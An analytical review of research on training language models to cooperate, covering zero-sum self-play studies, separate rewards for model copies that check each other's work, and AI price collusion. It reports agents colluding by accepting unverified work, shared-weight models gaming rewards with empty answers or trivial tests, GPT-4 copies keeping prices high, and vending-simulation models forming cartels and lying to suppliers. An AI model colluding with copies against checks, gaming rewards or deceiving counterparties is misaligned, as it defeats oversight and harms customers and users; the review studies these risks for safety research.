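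Rewarding a model only when its side won worked poorly. In Avalon, its average reward rose from about 0.23 to 0.39, but the mean over all of training was only 0.25. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at 0.88 but ended at 0.38. A win depends on what everyone said and did, so the model learns little from it about whether it read the other players correctly.

The researchers then gave models transcripts of games and rewarded them for naming the hidden players correctly. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The model had no stake in the games and was scored on its predictions, much as in pretraining. A clear training signal improved this part of understanding others more than having a stake in the game did.

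Models also learned to influence other players' votes when the reward directly measured this influence, though the gains depended more on how the researchers defined the reward. Like commitment in Chicken, players can use this skill for joint gain or for one side's advantage.

### The training that claim C warns against

Self-play on zero-sum games has become a way to improve reasoning. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play against themselves at noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a game named Simple Negotiation. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the games involved benchmark problems. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 game records from a stronger model raised the average only to 39.7%.

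The third game's name is a little misleading because the game is zero-sum. Players bargain over resources that each values privately, much as in the fruit game, but a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and a draw earns 0, so no deal can raise both players' rewards. A model can practise the vocabulary and arithmetic of bargaining in this game without ever being rewarded for finding a deal that suits both sides.

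Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scaled this up in *GAMESMITH* by having a language model write 26 more zero-sum games. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing the games, which raised its average on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. Self-play then raised it to 64.9%, so most of the improvement came from imitation. Imitating the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems gave 60.8%, so the games helped, but competition accounts for only part of the total gain.

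Neither study measured cooperation before and after training. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund SPIRAL, but SPIRAL tested models on reasoning problems and competitive games and left cooperative games to future work.

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this question in *MARSHAL*. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi. The model trained only on noughts and crosses also improved steadily at the small Hanabi, finishing with a normalised score of 50.5, compared with 55.6 for the model trained on Hanabi itself.

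Yuan and colleagues also tested the models in AutoGen, a system in which several copies of a model answer questions together. The original model averaged 79.1% across seven benchmarks. The poker and Hanabi models both averaged 81.5%, and a model trained on all three games averaged 82.2%. The tie between poker and Hanabi gives little support to the researchers' conclusion that cooperative training helps most in a cooperative system. The differences are also small, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 questions.

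These results count against claim A if it is read broadly, as saying that zero-sum games teach nothing useful for cooperation. They don't rule out the narrower version, because the models may only have become better at planning and at keeping track of a game. Both skills help in Hanabi, which the models played with copies of themselves. MARSHAL doesn't show whether zero-sum training makes a model more likely to defect on a partner, or worse at telling a trustworthy partner from a liar.

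Finding out would take more than comparing a model's one-off choices before and after the training. In COOPSHIFT, Liu and colleagues compared post-training stages using the public goods game, the shared-resource game and the volunteer game. In all three, models trained on preferences or rewards cooperated more in one-off decisions than models trained only on demonstrations, but less in repeated play. A fair test would have the models play each other and partners from other training runs. It would not be hard to arrange, since the MARSHAL models and the code for Piche and colleagues' three dilemmas are public.

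## Separate rewards for copies of one model

Developers sometimes want AI systems *not* to cooperate. If one copy of a model writes a program and another copy checks it, the check is of little use unless the second copy will reject bad work by the first. One safety proposal is to reward each copy only for its own short task, so that training gives copies no reason to help one another. This proposal is in tension with claim C, that developers should train AI systems in games where the players can gain by cooperating.

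### A copy that checks another's work

Suppose one copy writes a program and another checks it, and each earns a point only if the checker approves the program. The checker sees signs of a bug and puts the chance that the program works at 20%. Under this team reward, approving the program still earns the checker more than rejecting it. Now suppose the copies are rewarded separately, based on hidden tests. The author earns a point if the program passes, and the checker earns a point if its verdict agrees with the tests. Approving now earns the checker 0.2 points on average, and rejecting earns 0.8.

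A team reward doesn't always have this effect. If the team lost a point for every broken program it approved, the checker would do better to reject this one. Separate rewards also don't always remove the reason to help. Suppose the author's point depends on the checker's approval instead of the tests, and the copies swap roles after every program. If all the programs are as doubtful as this one, two copies that always approve will each average 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 points per pair of programs, while two that always reject will each average 0.8. Rejecting still gives the checker more points on any single program, so the copies are in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and could learn to trade favours. The proposal therefore specifies short tasks, because a copy whose reward stops at the end of the current task gains nothing from a favour returned later.

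Rewarding accuracy can also fail when agents don't trade favours. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied two agents running on the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, for ten rounds. In each round, both agents did a task and then judged each other's work. An agent could accept work only after reading the complete log of how the other agent did it. But the logs ran to thousands of characters and the agents could exchange only about 1,000, so the rules required them to reject the work every time.

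The feedback, however, graded each verdict by whether the work was correct, and about 87% of it was. If the work is correct with probability p and an accurate verdict earns 10 points, accepting unseen work earns 10p on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). At p = 0.87, that is 8.7 points against 1.3. An extra penalty for accepting bad work helps only if it is large enough. Suppose an accurate verdict earns 1 and an inaccurate one loses 1, with a further loss of λ for accepting bad work. Accepting unseen work still pays whenever

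p > (2 + λ)/(4 + λ).

At p = 0.87, λ would have to exceed about 11, and the necessary penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1, so skipping the check becomes more tempting as workers improve.

No agent broke the rule in the first round, but all had broken it by the sixth. Over the ten rounds, both agents accepted each other's work without the log 65% of the time. Luo and colleagues call this collusion, though the agents were not obviously doing each other favours. Untrained agents were also paired with partners that had learned to keep the rule and so nearly always rejected their work. The untrained agents still accepted their partners' work without the log 69% of the time, compared with 72.5% when both agents were untrained. They seem to have followed the feedback regardless of what their partners did.

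Luo and colleagues largely fixed the problem by rewarding correct verdicts only when the agent had received the full log. In training, a right verdict with the log earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting lost 1, even if the work was correct. After 192 six-round training games, both agents accepted without the log in only 1% of rounds, and they solved about as many of their own tasks as before. When there was room to send the log, they accepted the work 92% of the time once it arrived, the same as before training, so they had not simply learned to reject everything.

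The agents' rewards were only partly separate. For each message it sent, an agent received the average of both agents' verdict rewards, so each agent had a reason to help the other get the log. Sharing this part of the reward did no visible harm here, because it rewarded proper checking.

### One network, two jobs

Copies of a model share weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A reward that one copy earns therefore also changes how the other behaves.

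*Code-A1* (2026) describes the problem in models that write both programs and the tests for them. A model that can see the program it is testing writes trivial tests, because the reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing. *Code-A1* therefore trains two separate models with opposed rewards. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) keeps a single model but separates the rewards. Only tests from an existing dataset count towards the reward for a program, so the model can't raise that reward by writing easy tests. Its reward for testing depends first on writing valid tests and later on writing tests that expose faulty programs.

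Separate rewards may still not be enough. *V1* (2026) also trains one model to solve problems and to judge solutions, with a separate reward for each job. *V1* warns that if the judge trains on pairs of wrong answers, the model may start producing empty ones. An empty answer gets the solver no reward, but it is very easy to judge, so the judge gets a high reward, which trains the network they share.

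Luo and colleagues found a milder effect of the same kind. After four training updates that rewarded agents only for the checking and related messages and notes, they solved 80.8% of their own tasks, down from 85.8% before training. When training also rewarded them for their own tasks, they solved 86.7%.

### What cooperative-AI researchers concede

Dafoe and colleagues devoted a section of their 2020 paper to the downsides of cooperative skill. Cooperation can harm people outside the group, as when firms fix prices, students share exam answers or a peer reviewer asks for payment for a favourable review. A copy that approves another copy's flawed work is much like the corrupt reviewer.

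These skills can also be used to deceive and threaten. To communicate when interests conflict, an agent must be able to judge whether others are honest and to make them believe what it says. Both abilities help an agent that lies. An agent that can make credible promises can often make credible threats too.

It may be hard to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to coerce. Groups often sustain cooperation by punishing rule-breakers, which is a form of coercion. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents that learn to cooperate through competition between groups may become better at coercion.

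They reply with the hypothesis that large increases in cooperative competence tend to make society better off overall if enough parties share in them. They think the benefit to participants, which cooperation brings by definition, will often outweigh the side effects on everyone else. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody makes them, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. They also point to history, in which large cooperative structures, from many-celled organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than small parasitic ones. They suggest looking for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Cheap talk may be one, because a listener can ignore it if it does no good.

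These arguments are strongest when everyone affected can take part. They are weaker when copies check each other's work, because the person relying on the check takes no part in the copies' interaction and may have no comparable skill to offset their advantage. Being able to ignore cheap talk does not protect that person either, since the copies send the messages to each other. Dafoe and colleagues accept that their argument depends on the social context and on how the skill spreads, and call this an important open question.

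### Sellers that keep prices high

The 2020 paper mentioned the risk that pricing software would collude without any communication. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this with two copies of GPT-4 that set prices for competing firms. Over 300 periods, each copy saw both firms' recent prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Each copy was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was a computer, and the copies could communicate only through their prices.

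If each firm considered only the current period, both would charge 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. When the instructions pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, the copies charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 periods. When the instructions instead repeated that profit was important, prices were considerably higher, and the firms together earned almost as much as the monopolist would. In a 2026 repeat with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused instructions, the average price was 1.79.

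The copies seem to have kept prices up by a gradual form of tit-for-tat. When one copy cut its price, the other tended to charge less for several periods, and when one raised its price, the other tended to charge more for several periods. The copies also wrote in their notes that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The copy then set higher prices than it had with its own notes.

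Each copy worked only for its own firm, but having separate goals did not prevent the copies from cooperating on price. The firms could gain together at their customers' expense, and 300 periods left plenty of time for retaliation. Nobody had trained the copies together on pricing, so the behaviour must have come from their general training. Rewarding copies separately in later training would not necessarily remove it. Telling the copies to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed the average price, which was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under otherwise similar instructions.

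Models can also collude openly when allowed to talk. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run competing vending machines for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes one test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

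Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The two models faced different rivals, so the comparison is not exact. But Opus 5.5 evidently recognised the opportunity to collude, which suggests a change of disposition rather than a loss of skill. The change was narrow, since Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. It once told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it had actually been paying.

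### Would the skill carry over to copies?

Developers could try to pursue both aims by training a model to bargain and keep promises with unrelated partners, while rewarding its copies separately whenever they work together. But a model that has learned to return favours may also return them to its own copy.

Cooperative habits sometimes carry over to partners they don't suit. Shared-reward agents in Melting Pot apparently went on cooperating with defectors, and so did the language models that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' points. Restraint can carry over too. In the study by Luo and colleagues, an agent trained alongside its own copy accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts when paired with an untrained partner, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in its place. The trained agent also kept to the rule when the researchers reworded it or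 changed the message limit.

All of this evidence concerns habits that agents learned with copies and then applied to others, whereas the worry about checkers is that they will apply habits learned with others to copies. The untrained partner was also fairly familiar, since it was the same model without the extra training. A more direct test would train one of two versions of a model to cooperate with unrelated partners, then compare how willing each version is to approve flawed work by its own copy.

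A model could in principle learn to treat copies differently if it can recognise them. GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the cat-and-dog game when it was told that its partner was an identical copy. But recognising a copy could also help a model collude with it. Copies need less negotiation than strangers because they are likely to share habits and read signals the same way.

### Would capable systems cooperate anyway?

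The two aims would conflict less if developers did not have to teach cooperation at all. Dafoe's by-product view suggests they might not have to, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) mentions another reason to think so: destructive conflict can leave every side worse off, so one might expect intelligent agents to learn to avoid it. The case seems stronger if the agents are also aligned, meaning they reliably pursue what their users want, because users generally want to avoid ruinous conflicts.

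Baumann replies that cooperation is a distinct skill that intelligence does not guarantee. People are intelligent and still fight wars, because they cannot bind themselves to an agreement, disagree about what is fair, or misjudge the other side's strength and intentions. Learning agents also tend to overlook the delayed harm from defecting. Alignment solves only part of the problem, because two agents that faithfully serve different users still have to divide what they gain together, and each may have good reason to doubt what the other tells it.

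Evidence on whether more capable models cooperate more is mixed, and some of it concerns collusion, which is unwanted cooperation. Luo and colleagues compared their trained model with ten models from an earlier study of the same checking game. Of those ten, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and colluded in 82% of rounds. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% and had the lowest collusion rate, 14%. In *Colosseum* (2026), by contrast, larger models tended to collude less in their actions when two agents had a secret channel, though the paper presents this only as an exploratory observation. Neither result shows how well the models reach fair deals.

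If general ability brings cooperative skill with it, copies of a model will have that skill whether or not anyone trains them to cooperate with each other. Separate rewards could then only leave a checker without a motive to use that skill, and developers would still have to make sure that no other part of the training gave it one.
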